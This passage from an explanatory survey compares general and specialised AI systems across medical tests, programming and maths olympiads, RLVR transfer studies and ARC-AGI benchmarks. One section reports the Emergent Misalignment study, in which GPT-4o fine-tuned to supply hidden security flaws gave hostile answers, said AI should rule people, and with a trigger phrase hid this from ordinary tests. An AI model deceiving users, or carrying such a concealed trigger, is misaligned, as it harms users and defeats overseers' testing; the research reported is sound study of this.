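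Each study took its real questions from users of one kind of system, and that kind of system did better. Feng and colleagues used questions that had been put to OpenEvidence, and the NYU team used questions from a hospital version of ChatGPT. Doctors probably ask the two systems different things. Adam Rodman, a doctor who was not involved in the NYU study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case.

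Both studies also have weaknesses. OpenEvidence ran Feng and colleagues' survey and paid the doctors, and only about 1% of those invited completed it. The NYU team used 12 doctors from one institution, and OpenEvidence accused the team of hiding a conflict of interest, which Oermann denied. Feng and colleagues' result was weaker but still held for doctors without an OpenEvidence account and for questions from a public test.

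The tools were compared on only partly equal terms. Feng and colleagues let the general models search the web but gave them little guidance on how to answer a doctor, while OpenEvidence is a finished product designed for doctors. Their study therefore cannot separate the effect of medical training from that of better sources or a more suitable style of answer.

### A programming olympiad

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares a specialised system, o1-ioi, with a more general successor. OpenAI built o1-ioi by training o1, a reasoning model, further on programming problems, and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Contestants there write programs to solve six hard problems and may submit up to 50 attempts at each.

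Engineers designed o1-ioi's strategy by hand. For each part of a problem, the system wrote 10,000 programs. Another program ran them on 256 test inputs and grouped those whose outputs matched on every input, since matching programs are more likely to be correct. It then ranked the groups and submitted programs from the best ones. The system scored 213 points out of 600, and a gold medal required about 360. Choosing 50 submissions at random would have scored about 156.

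OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer reasoning model without this strategy. For each problem, o3 wrote 1,024 programs, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. This run scored 395.64. o3 often wrote a slow but simple program to check the answers of a faster one, a habit it developed through reinforcement learning without anyone programming it in.

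The comparison was unequal in both directions. OpenAI had used more computing power to train o3 and given it more recent data, though still from before the olympiad, but let it write far fewer programs per problem. Comparing o1 with o1-ioi is a fairer test of specialisation. On simulated contests from the website Codeforces, extra training on programming raised o1's rating from 1673 to 1807, and the hand-designed strategy raised it to 2214. Specialisation helped o1, but o3 reached 2724. OpenAI did not report a version of o3 with both the extra training and the strategy, which might have done better.

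Hand-designed strategies remained useful for weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) brought gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, to gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad with a hand-designed strategy that also grouped and ranked programs.

### The mathematical olympiads of 2024 and 2025

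DeepMind tested two specialised systems on the problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. DeepMind trained it on about a million problems with the learning algorithm from AlphaZero. AlphaGeometry 2 solves geometry problems using a language model that suggests extra points and lines to draw, and a second program that works out what follows from them by fixed rules. Together, the two systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

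The general language models that solved five problems in 2025 read them in ordinary English and finished within the contestants' time limit. Calling them general needs some qualification, because Google said it had trained Gemini Deep Think further on multi-step mathematical reasoning and given it a collection of good solutions and some advice on olympiad problems. OpenAI described its model as a general reasoning model, but outsiders could not check how it was trained.

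The scores cannot show how much better the later systems were, because the two years had different problems and the companies did not publish the computing power used. They do show that a model working in ordinary language no longer needed a formal proof system to reach this level. AlphaProof kept one important advantage, because a program can check its Lean proofs, while human graders had to read the 2025 proofs.

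### Where specialised systems remain ahead

In Sellergren and colleagues' results, specialised training has a much clearer lead for medical images than for exams. The table shows accuracy in per cent, except for chest X-rays, where it shows F1 scores. The two models in the middle columns have the same size and basic design.

| Images | MedGemma, 27 billion weights | Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
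|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 75.3 | 20.3 | 27.7 |
| Tissue under a microscope | 71.6 | 42.2 | 42.7 |
| Chest X-rays | 49.9 | 26.2 | 37.0 |
| Skin | 71.7 | 66.9 | 81.0 |

MedGemma's large gains over Gemma 3 must come mostly from medical training data. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger general model, beat MedGemma only on skin, perhaps because ordinary photographs of skin are much more common on the web than retina scans. Only the chest X-rays came from a source that MedGemma had never trained on, so its lead on retinas and tissue may partly come from having trained on images from the same collections. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and newer general models may have narrowed the gap.

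Specialised systems are also the standard tools for predicting protein structure and for fast neural-network weather forecasting, partly because they learn from data that ordinary text hardly contains. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein system, learned from structures that biologists had measured in the laboratory. It also compares a protein with its relatives in other species, because two parts that change together over evolution probably touch. Its design includes some geometry, so it can work directly with positions in space. Weather networks learn from decades of temperature, pressure and wind records from around the globe. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put one into daily use in 2025.

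Chess engines have a different advantage, which is search. Stockfish, one of the strongest, examines millions of positions a second and uses a small neural network to evaluate them. A language model that chooses a move by predicting text searches far less.

Specialised models can also be cheaper. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a network of 0.1 billion weights that sorts patients' messages by what the patients need. It did better than two much larger language models, one general and one medical. The comparison was unequal, since only the small network had trained on the hospital's own messages. But a hospital that has such data can get good results from a small model, and would have little reason to pay for a large one with abilities it doesn't need.

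### Many narrow systems behind a switch

A sceptic can accept that general models match specialised ones and still deny that they are general, arguing that each is a collection of narrow systems with a switch that sends each task to the right one. A viewpoint article in the magazine Communications of the ACM, written soon after DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, called this the "Big Switch" approach. It said most people thought this approach inadequate because it would not combine different mental processes as people routinely do. The article predicted that automation would come from a coalition of narrow systems, with people deciding which one to use.

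Tool use fits this description best. A language model can write a command, such as a request for Stockfish to analyse a chess position, and another program runs it and adds the result to the model's input. The combined system plays excellent chess, but the language model itself has not learned to play that well. Unlike a simple switch, though, the model has to recognise when a tool would help, write a correct command and use the answer in the rest of its work.

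The objection also seems to fit mixture-of-experts models, a common design for large language models. Like the MultiModel of 2017, they have some layers with a pool of experts (small sub-networks) and use only a few of them for each token. A small network called the router gives every expert a score and picks the highest. The layer's output is

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where x is the list of numbers that represents the token at that layer, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is its share, based on the router's score. The sum covers only the chosen experts. This allows a model to have a very large number of weights without using them all for every token.

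The name "experts" is misleading, because nobody assigns them to subjects. The router and the experts learn together, and the router chooses again for every token at every layer that contains experts. Mixtral, a model that the French company Mistral released in 2023, has 32 of these layers with eight experts each, and uses two per token in each layer. With 28 possible pairs per layer, a token could take more than 10⁴⁶ routes through the network. Mistral found nearly the same pattern of expert use for biology, philosophy and scientific papers in general. The choice seemed to depend more on grammar than on subject. In OLMoE, an open model with 64 smaller experts per layer, the experts specialised more by domain, particularly for scientific papers and computer code. Experts can therefore divide the work partly by domain, though the degree varies between models, and every token also passes through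 layers that the whole model shares.

The objection can be tested more directly. If a model were a set of separate systems, changing a component used for one task would not affect the others, and training on one task would neither help nor harm another. In 2025, Anthropic tested the first prediction on its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that many of the same internal components were active each time. When they replaced the pattern for "opposite" with one for "synonym", the model gave a synonym instead in all three languages. This is good evidence of shared components, though only for one simple task in different languages.

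The evidence on training also counts against separate systems. Cai and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and it got worse at chat, so the two skills must have depended on some of the same weights. That rules out complete separation, but sharing weights would hardly make a system more general if it only did harm. Transfer is better evidence because it shows that the shared part is useful. English text helped networks learn Python, and instruction tuning helped FLAN with kinds of task it had not been tuned on. A system that only switched between finished narrow systems would show neither benefit.

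## 2025 and 2026: whether training on maths and code improves other abilities

Reasoning models such as o3 got much of their skill from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Most published work uses problems from mathematics and programming. Since 2025, several groups have tested whether training on these problems also makes a model better in other domains, such as biology or conversation.

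### Eight attempts at one problem

Suppose the problem is to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 20. The training data holds only the question and the final answer, 210, with no worked solution. A common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then takes four steps:

1. The model writes eight answers, each with its reasoning. It chooses every token partly at random, so the answers differ.
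2. A program finds the final number in each answer and compares it with 210. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. Suppose two answers are right.
3. As in SEAgent's training, the program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the result, A, is 1.73 for the two right answers and −0.58 for the six wrong ones.
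4. Training shifts the weights so that answers with a positive A become more likely and those with a negative A less likely.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, write the quantity that the last step tries to increase as

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where ρ is the probability that the updated model gives to an answer, divided by the probability it had when the model wrote it. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, a common choice, a right answer gets no further push once it has become 20% more likely. This stops one lucky batch from changing the model too much.

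The program never checks the reasoning. One right answer may come from pairing 1 with 20, 2 with 19 and so on, then multiplying 21 by 10, while the other may come from two mistakes that cancel out. Training makes both more likely. Over thousands of problems, sound methods produce right answers more often than mistakes do, so training strengthens them more.

If all eight answers are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, calculate that a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem gets all eight wrong 66% of the time. So with right-or-wrong rewards, this training can only build on what the model already does occasionally.

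Reinforcement learning also needs a way to check answers. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) used three kinds of check. For maths, logic puzzles and questions about tables, a program compares the final answer with the correct one. For code, a checking program runs the model's code on test cases. For science, a small language model judges whether the answer means the same as the reference answer. Nobody has a similar check for a legal strategy or a business plan, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has objected that some domains cannot be practised at scale. If the gains stayed in the trained domains, reinforcement learning would produce systems excellent at maths and programming and ordinary at everything else, which is close to what the critics of 2015 would have expected.

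### Training on maths alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3-14B-Base on maths problems only. A base model has been through pre-training but not the later training that turns it into an assistant. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, using only the final answers as a guide. They trained another by supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitated correct solutions that a larger model had written to the same problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

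| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions about a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Both methods taught the model maths, but imitation made it worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. Among more than 20 other open models the team tested, those trained by reinforcement learning also transferred their gains to other tasks better. This is probably because a model trained by reinforcement learning practises on its own answers, so training changes less of what it already does. After reinforcement learning, the model's word probabilities stayed much closer to the base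 model's, and on maths problems the words whose probabilities shifted most included connectives such as "But" and "So".

To compare models by a single number, Huan and colleagues defined a Transferability Index. They first take the relative gain on each test and average it over a group of tests:

ΔR = average of (score after − score before) / score before

The index divides the gain on another group of tests by the gain in maths:

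TI = 100 × ΔR(other tests) / ΔR(maths tests)

A value of 50 means the relative gain elsewhere was half the gain in maths, and a negative value means the model got worse elsewhere. The copy trained by reinforcement learning had a value of 79.6 on other reasoning tests and 29.3 on tests that need little reasoning.

These values overstate the transfer. Dividing by the earlier score gives too much weight to tests on which the base model did badly. Planning, with a relative gain of 511%, accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the first value, and CoQA accounts for a similar share of the second. Without those two tests, the two values would be about 15 and 5. A small gain in maths also inflates the index, which is why another copy, trained to imitate solutions written without long reasoning, scored 741.5 on other reasoning.

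The base model's 10% score on planning and conversation may not reflect its knowledge either. A base model can know an answer but lose the mark by not stating it in the form the test expects. Practice on maths problems teaches it to finish with a clear answer, which helps on nearly every test. The gains in programming and science are better evidence of transfer, because the base model was already doing reasonably well there.

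### Which domains help which

Cheng and colleagues tested how training in each of six domains affects performance in the others, using a collection of problems called GURU. The domains were maths, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program will do without running it) and questions about tables. They trained six copies of Qwen2.5, each on 3,000 problems from one domain, and tested every copy on all six domains. They did this with two sizes of the model, one with 7 billion weights and one with 32 billion.

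Training on other domains improved results in maths, programming and science, while results in logic, simulation and tables improved mainly with training on the same domain. Even in maths and programming, training on other domains helped much more on easy tests than on hard ones. A copy of the model trained on all six domains, with the same 3,000 problems from each, did about as well in every domain as the copy trained on that domain alone, so the domains interfered with each other only slightly.

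The difficulty of the problems also affected transfer. When Cheng and colleagues replaced a varied set of maths problems with mostly hard ones, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on HumanEval, an easy programming test, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

Some transfer is hard to explain as a shared skill. In *Reasoning Gym*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on puzzle games that a program generates and checks. Its accuracy in algebra rose from 23.8% to 45.6%. The team attributes the gain to skill at satisfying constraints, which games and algebra both require. But the model learned very little about games. In a companion experiment, a copy trained on several games solved only 3.3% of the puzzles in a new game. It seems more likely that the training taught something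 less specific, such as working in steps or presenting an answer properly. However, accuracy fell from 6.5% to 4.3% on ARC puzzles, which ask for the rule behind a pattern of coloured squares.

Li and colleagues found that training on maths improved a model's results on logic puzzles but lowered its average programming score. After training on 10,000 maths problems, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model's average on logic puzzles rose from 9.1% to 24.1%, while its programming average fell from 67.5% to 60.6%. Its score on one programming test, HumanEval, rose from 70.1% to 82.0%, but its score on the other, MBPP, fell from 64.8% to 39.2%. Training on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, cut the programming average to 29.6%. The assistant version's programming average fell by about as much as the base model's after the maths problems, from 72.9%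 to 65.8%, but only to 70.5% after Countdown.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Where and What to Reward?* that maths training can also improve programming. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 maths problems, its score rose from 58.5% to 82.9% on HumanEval and from 44.1% to 61.1% on MBPP. The two teams used different models, problems and prompts. Li and colleagues also found that scores dropped severely when test prompts were laid out differently from training prompts, so part of the drop in their programming scores may have come from the form of the answers.

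Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compared maths, programming, general knowledge and SQL, a language for querying databases. They report a guaranteed minimum for each accuracy, which the true value exceeds with high probability:

minimum = measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) × √(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

Here m is the number of test problems, n the number of answers to each, and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. With 4,096 problems, 64 answers to each and a δ of 5%, the guaranteed minimum is about 2.4 points below the measured accuracy. Training on maths helped other domains the most, improving results in all three and raising general knowledge by at least 25.9 points. SQL was the most isolated domain, since no model trained on another domain had a guaranteed minimum above 13% on it. After training on SQL, the guaranteed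 minimum for maths was 4.0 points below the base model's accuracy, though more than half of that gap is the safety margin in the formula.

| Study | Model | Trained on | Improved elsewhere | Little changed or worse elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3, 14 billion | Maths | Programming 29.7 → 40.6, science 42.6 → 57.7 | Following instructions 69.2 → 70.0 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7 and 32 billion | Six domains, separately | Maths, programming, science | Logic, simulation, tables |
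| Stojanovski and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Games | Algebra 23.8 → 45.6 | ARC puzzles 6.5 → 4.3 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Maths | Logic puzzles 9.1 → 24.1 | Programming 67.5 → 60.6 |
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | Maths | Programming (HumanEval) 58.5 → 82.9 | Science 43.4 → 43.4 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3.5, 4 billion | Maths | General knowledge, by at least 25.9 | – |
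| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3.5, 4 billion | SQL | General knowledge | Maths, minimum 4.0 below the base model |

Transfer between domains is common in these experiments, and training on maths often produces it. But results for the same pair of domains can differ between studies. Maths training raised scores on GPQA, a science test, by 15 points in Huan and colleagues' study but left them unchanged in Yin and colleagues' study.

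Models may often carry over a way of working from one subject to another. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 on maths problems while letting it write and run short programs. The 7-billion-parameter version then scored 73.6% on a set of questions from many subjects, including physics, business and biology, compared with 60.4% for the ordinary assistant version without tools. It had learned no chemistry from the maths problems, but it could write a program to solve the equation in a chemistry question. On GPQA, which depends more on knowledge, it was only about 3 points ahead.

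### Abilities that were already there

Many researchers think this kind of training mostly brings out abilities that a model already has from pre-training. This elicitation explanation fits the pattern Cheng and colleagues found. The web has a lot of maths, programs and science, so a model already has plenty of ability in those domains, and almost any practice might bring it out. Logic grids and simulated programs are rarer in pre-training data, so a model has to practise them directly.

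The usual test compares a model's first try with its best of many. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If each answer is right with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An invented example with two problems shows how training can raise a model's first-try score but lower its score over 256 tries. Before training, the model solves each problem 2% of the time, so it almost always solves both at least once in 256 tries. After training, it is more reliable on one problem it could already solve, succeeding 60% of the time, but it never solves the other. Its average success rate on the first try has risen from 2% to 30%, while its average over 256 tries has fallen from 99% to 50%.

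Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that training often improved pass@k only for small k, and that for large k the trained models were often worse than their base models, according to the summary in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026). In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), Bangera and Gupta followed OLMo-2, a 1-billion-parameter model, through training on school maths. Its accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3% on the first try and from 94.5% to 96.9% over 256 tries, so training did not narrow the range of problems it could solve. Bangera and Gupta conclude that the model already had the knowledge before this training, which is reasonable given the 94.5%. However, many school problems have small whole numbers as answers, so a model can get some right by luck in 256 tries.

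Several other results support the same conclusion. Yin and colleagues trained a copy of their model on ordinary chat requests, with its answers rated by a second model that had learned human preferences and never saw a correct answer. This copy scored 79.2% on MATH500, while the copy trained on maths scored 79.8% and the base model 71.6%. Chat training improved the score almost as much as maths training did, so the improvement is unlikely to come from learning new mathematics. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which random or deliberately wrong rewards still raised maths scores, mostly in Qwen models. When Li and colleagues trained their base model on code, its score on one kind of logic puzzle rose from 0.3% to 31.2%, but the assistant version had scored 31.5% before this training.

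Perhaps the most striking evidence is how small the change in Zhu and colleagues' models was. Their method compresses what the model gained from training into a small set of adjustments. For maths, these take up 7,726 bits, less than a kilobyte, yet the compressed models kept 84% to 97% of the accuracy of the fully trained ones. So small an adjustment to 4 billion weights is easier to understand as a change in how the model uses what it knows, though Zhu and colleagues describe the gains as new capabilities.

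### Evidence that training adds something

The elicitation explanation does not account for every result. In Zebra puzzles, the solver works out from clues who lives in which house and owns which pet. Cheng and colleagues' two models trained on all the GURU data found solutions to these puzzles that their base models did not find in many tries. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.4%, while three models trained from the same base mainly on maths or science scored 1% or less. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with the trained one at 64 tries, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but the 32-billion-parameter base model never caught up. Cheng and colleagues also undid some of the narrowing by making the trained model choose its words more randomly. Pass@k therefore depends partly on sampling settings and is an imperfect measure of what a model can do.

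Better presentation of answers cannot explain all the gains either. Yin and colleagues sorted the errors on MATH500 and found that faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%, while badly presented answers made up only 1.8% before training. Their trained models also beat the base model on AIME at every k up to 32, although the curves might cross at larger k.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training builds new abilities by making simpler ones more reliable. If a problem takes 30 independent steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 44,000 tries. If training raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model succeeds about once in five tries. It has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem it almost never solved before. Whether to call that a new ability is partly a matter of definition,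 but the improvement is what matters to anyone who wants the problem solved.

Studies disagree about what changes inside the models. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the weights move in nearly straight lines during training, and takes this to mean that training mostly amplifies ways of reasoning that were dominant early on. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning at the start of training but had one by the end. Neither result settles much, because 13 features are few and a feature can become useful for reasoning without being new.

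Elicitation probably explains most of the transfer between domains in these small models, especially the sudden jumps from very low scores. It explains less well what happens when a model is trained directly on a rare kind of problem. If training on maths brings out an ability in science that the model gained from text about science, then the broad pre-training made the model general, and the maths training only made that generality easier to see.

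### From small open models to the largest ones

Nearly all these experiments used Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion weights, and Qwen may be unusual. When Stojanovski and colleagues trained two 3-billion-weight models on generated maths problems, Qwen2.5's score on a standard maths test rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, while Meta's Llama 3.2 improved only from 45.1% to 46.2%. Many of the experiments also began with base models, which can gain a lot from learning to answer clearly. The leading companies start from models that already answer clearly, train them on many domains together, and publish few details. Outsiders cannot train a frontier model with and without the maths to measure its effect.

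Larger models could gain more or less from this training. The 32-billion-parameter model's lasting lead on AIME suggests that they may gain more. *ROSS* (2026) used a related method, retraining a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model on its own answers. Maths training raised the model's scores on every programming and instruction-following test. Code training left its maths scores about level, with a loss of 1.8 points on one competition and gains of 1.6 and 2.7 on two others. This model was more recent and had already been through reinforcement learning, so transfer is not limited to base models.

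The only very large model among these studies is Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with about a trillion weights. Mehta and colleagues trained it on 1,700 programming and command-line tasks, and it improved on all six outside tests. Its score on repairing real software rose from 60.1% to 64.8%, and its score on projects that take many hours rose from 1 to 5 out of 20. Most of the base model's failures were near misses. Its typical failed attempt at adding a feature still passed 86% of the tests for that feature. After training, the model missed fewer requirements and checked its work more thoroughly. Mehta and colleagues conclude that it learned to finish work rather than new facts about programming, which is consistent with elicitation. They work at Surge AI, the company that built the tasks. All six tests involve programming or command-line work, so the result is weak evidence about distant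 domains. An earlier experiment of theirs is more relevant, because training on office work without any programming raised the score on the same software-repair test from 20.5% to 26.3%.

### Side effects of narrow fine-tuning

The effects of training on a narrow task can also spread in unintended ways. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 1,000 false mathematical statements, each paired with a counterexample. They then tested it on true theorems in the same format. The original model recognised 27% of them as true, and the fine-tuned one recognised none, because it had learned to produce something that looked like a disproof for any statement. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only valid disproofs raised the figure to 65%, even though its training statements were also all false. Because the test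 contained only true theorems, a model that called everything true would have scored 100%, but the model trained with reinforcement learning had also become better at disproving false statements.

The best-known case concerns behaviour more than skill. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would wish for or how to make money quickly. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, and in some it said that AI should rule over people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

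The controls make the result convincing. A copy fine-tuned on secure code behaved normally, so fine-tuning on code alone did not cause the change. Another copy learned from the same insecure code, but in its examples the user asked for the flaws for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, and it behaved almost normally. The harm therefore came from what the examples implied about the assistant, which deceived users in one set and helped them in the other. When the team trained a copy to write insecure code only if the request contained a trigger phrase, its hostile answers also appeared only with that phrase, so an ordinary test would have missed them.

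GPT-4o's pre-training data included plenty of text about what a hostile machine would say about ruling people, which the 6,000 pieces of code used in fine-tuning could not have taught it. The fine-tuning most likely made a whole character more probable, including traits that have nothing to do with code.

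## 2024 to 2026: tests made of unfamiliar tasks

Scores on subjects that the training data covers are a poor guide to how a model would handle something new. François Chollet, the Google researcher who had reported diminishing returns in vision and speech in 2017, developed this point into a general argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task does not measure intelligence, because a developer can raise it as far as they like by adding training data or building knowledge into the program. DeepMind, for example, trained DQN on 924 hours of play for each Atari game. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires a new skill.

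### Chollet's definition

In simplified form, the definition is

intelligence = generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

averaged over a range of tasks that the system learns to a set standard. All three quantities are amounts of information, measured against the length of the shortest program that performs the task.

Generalisation difficulty is the share of that program someone would still have to write if they already had the shortest program that handles the training examples. If the test only repeats the training examples, the difficulty is zero, and a perfect score counts for nothing. Prior knowledge is the part of the solution that the system has before it starts the task. For a language model, that includes anything useful from pre-training. Experience is the relevant information the system receives while learning the task.

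Suppose two systems master the same card game, which has a generalisation difficulty of 0.4, and both begin with prior knowledge worth 0.1. One needs experience worth 0.1 and the other needs 0.7. The quick learner scores 2 and the slow one scores 0.5, although they play equally well.

Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word.

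### Coloured grids

Chollet's practical substitute was a set of puzzles called ARC, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle typically has two to six pairs of input and output grids, and every pair follows the same hidden rule. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. The grids have at most 30 by 30 squares and ten colours.

In one of the public puzzles, the solver must work out from examples that black areas enclosed by green turn yellow. The first example is a black grid in which six green squares surround two black ones, and only those two turn yellow in the output. This would also fit a narrower rule, that a black square turns yellow when it has green on all four sides. In the larger examples, though, whole black areas turn yellow if a green line closes around them and stay black if the line has a gap. A line still counts as closed where its squares touch only at their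 corners. The solver must then apply the rule to the test grid and get every square right.

A person needs no factual knowledge to solve these puzzles, only basic ideas such as inside and outside. Chollet restricted the puzzles to ideas that nearly everyone has, so that prior knowledge would give nobody much of an advantage. Each puzzle includes only a handful of examples, which limits the solver's experience with the task.

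GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved only about 5% in 2024, despite a great increase in scale. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75% at $200 per puzzle and 88% at more than $1,000 per puzzle, according to the forum post *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). Eleven months later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 75%, at 49 cents per puzzle. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

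These costs are for computation, which Chollet's formula does not include. A model that tries a thousand candidate rules on a puzzle has seen no more examples than one that tries a single rule. The formula alone therefore does not show that brute-force search is unintelligent. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, publishes costs next to scores.

Very small networks built only for these puzzles also do surprisingly well. The table gives results that ARC Prize reported for two of them and Cognizant's own figures for a third, from *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026). ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of puzzles in the same format.

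| Network | Training | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | One puzzle at a time, no other data | 20–34% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model, 7 million weights | Puzzles | 45% | 8% |
| Cognizant's network, 75 million weights | ARC data only | 76% | 17% |

Cognizant's network had two tries at each puzzle, all from the public set. The whole run, including training, took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. The network's designers preserved the two-dimensional layout of the grids and trained it on altered copies of the examples. In Chollet's terms, they had replaced experience with prior knowledge. The network is a narrow system, so its score of 76% on ARC-AGI-1 is not in itself evidence of generality. The same design scored much lower on ARC-AGI-2, where a high score is harder to explain by prior knowledge.

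The best score on ARC-AGI-2 was about 3% in May 2025. By the end of that year, the winner of ARC Prize's competition, which tightly limited computing power, had reached 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20. A system that the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% at about $30. It used a refinement loop, in which a program asks the model for a solution, checks the result, and sends back the errors for another try. By July 2026 the best score was above 90%.

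Some of this rise may come from familiarity with the puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, warned of a new kind of contamination, in which training makes a model familiar with the kind of puzzle without including the particular one. ARC Prize gave models the grids as numbers and never mentioned colours, yet Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning referred to the numbers by their correct ARC colours. Its training data must have included ARC material, though this doesn't show how much the exposure helped.

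### Games without instructions

ARC Prize changed the format in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of simple turn-based games on a grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what each action does, what the goal is, and how to reach it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. In an earlier preview, each game had eight to ten levels, and each level added something new to learn, so a player could not rely only on what had worked before.

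The score depends on how many actions a player takes. Efficiency could also cover time, computation or risk, but ARC Prize chose to count only actions, which works for both people and programs. In the preview, the number of actions only broke ties between agents that had completed the same number of levels. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) explains that an agent could take up to 96,000 steps in a game. That limit left a lot of room for trying everything.

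For the full version, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Under the scoring rule published with the test, a completed level earns

(human baseline / actions taken)²

with little or nothing extra for beating the baseline. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level earns nothing.

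The scores are therefore not percentages of games won. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this does not mean that each person solved every game. OpenAI estimated from the published records that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

At release, the best model scored about 0.5%. Models that could solve a good share of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles did very poorly on this test, which suggested that their skill with grids had not carried over to games. But a program connected the model to the game, and OpenAI argued that this program caused much of the failure.

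### The dispute over the harness

A harness is the program that shows a model the game's current state, passes its actions back, and controls how much of the earlier play it can see. Its design can determine how well the model scores. In March, a custom harness from Duke University raised Claude's score on one game from 0.25% to 97.1%, according to the news aggregator Particle News. ARC Prize continued to base its official scores on its own plain harness. The winner of ARC Prize's first open-source contest for these games, in June, gave a small language model a programming environment and had it treat each game as a coding problem.

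In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders examined why GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored only 7.8%, and criticized how the test harness handled the model's memory. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again at each turn. When this record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

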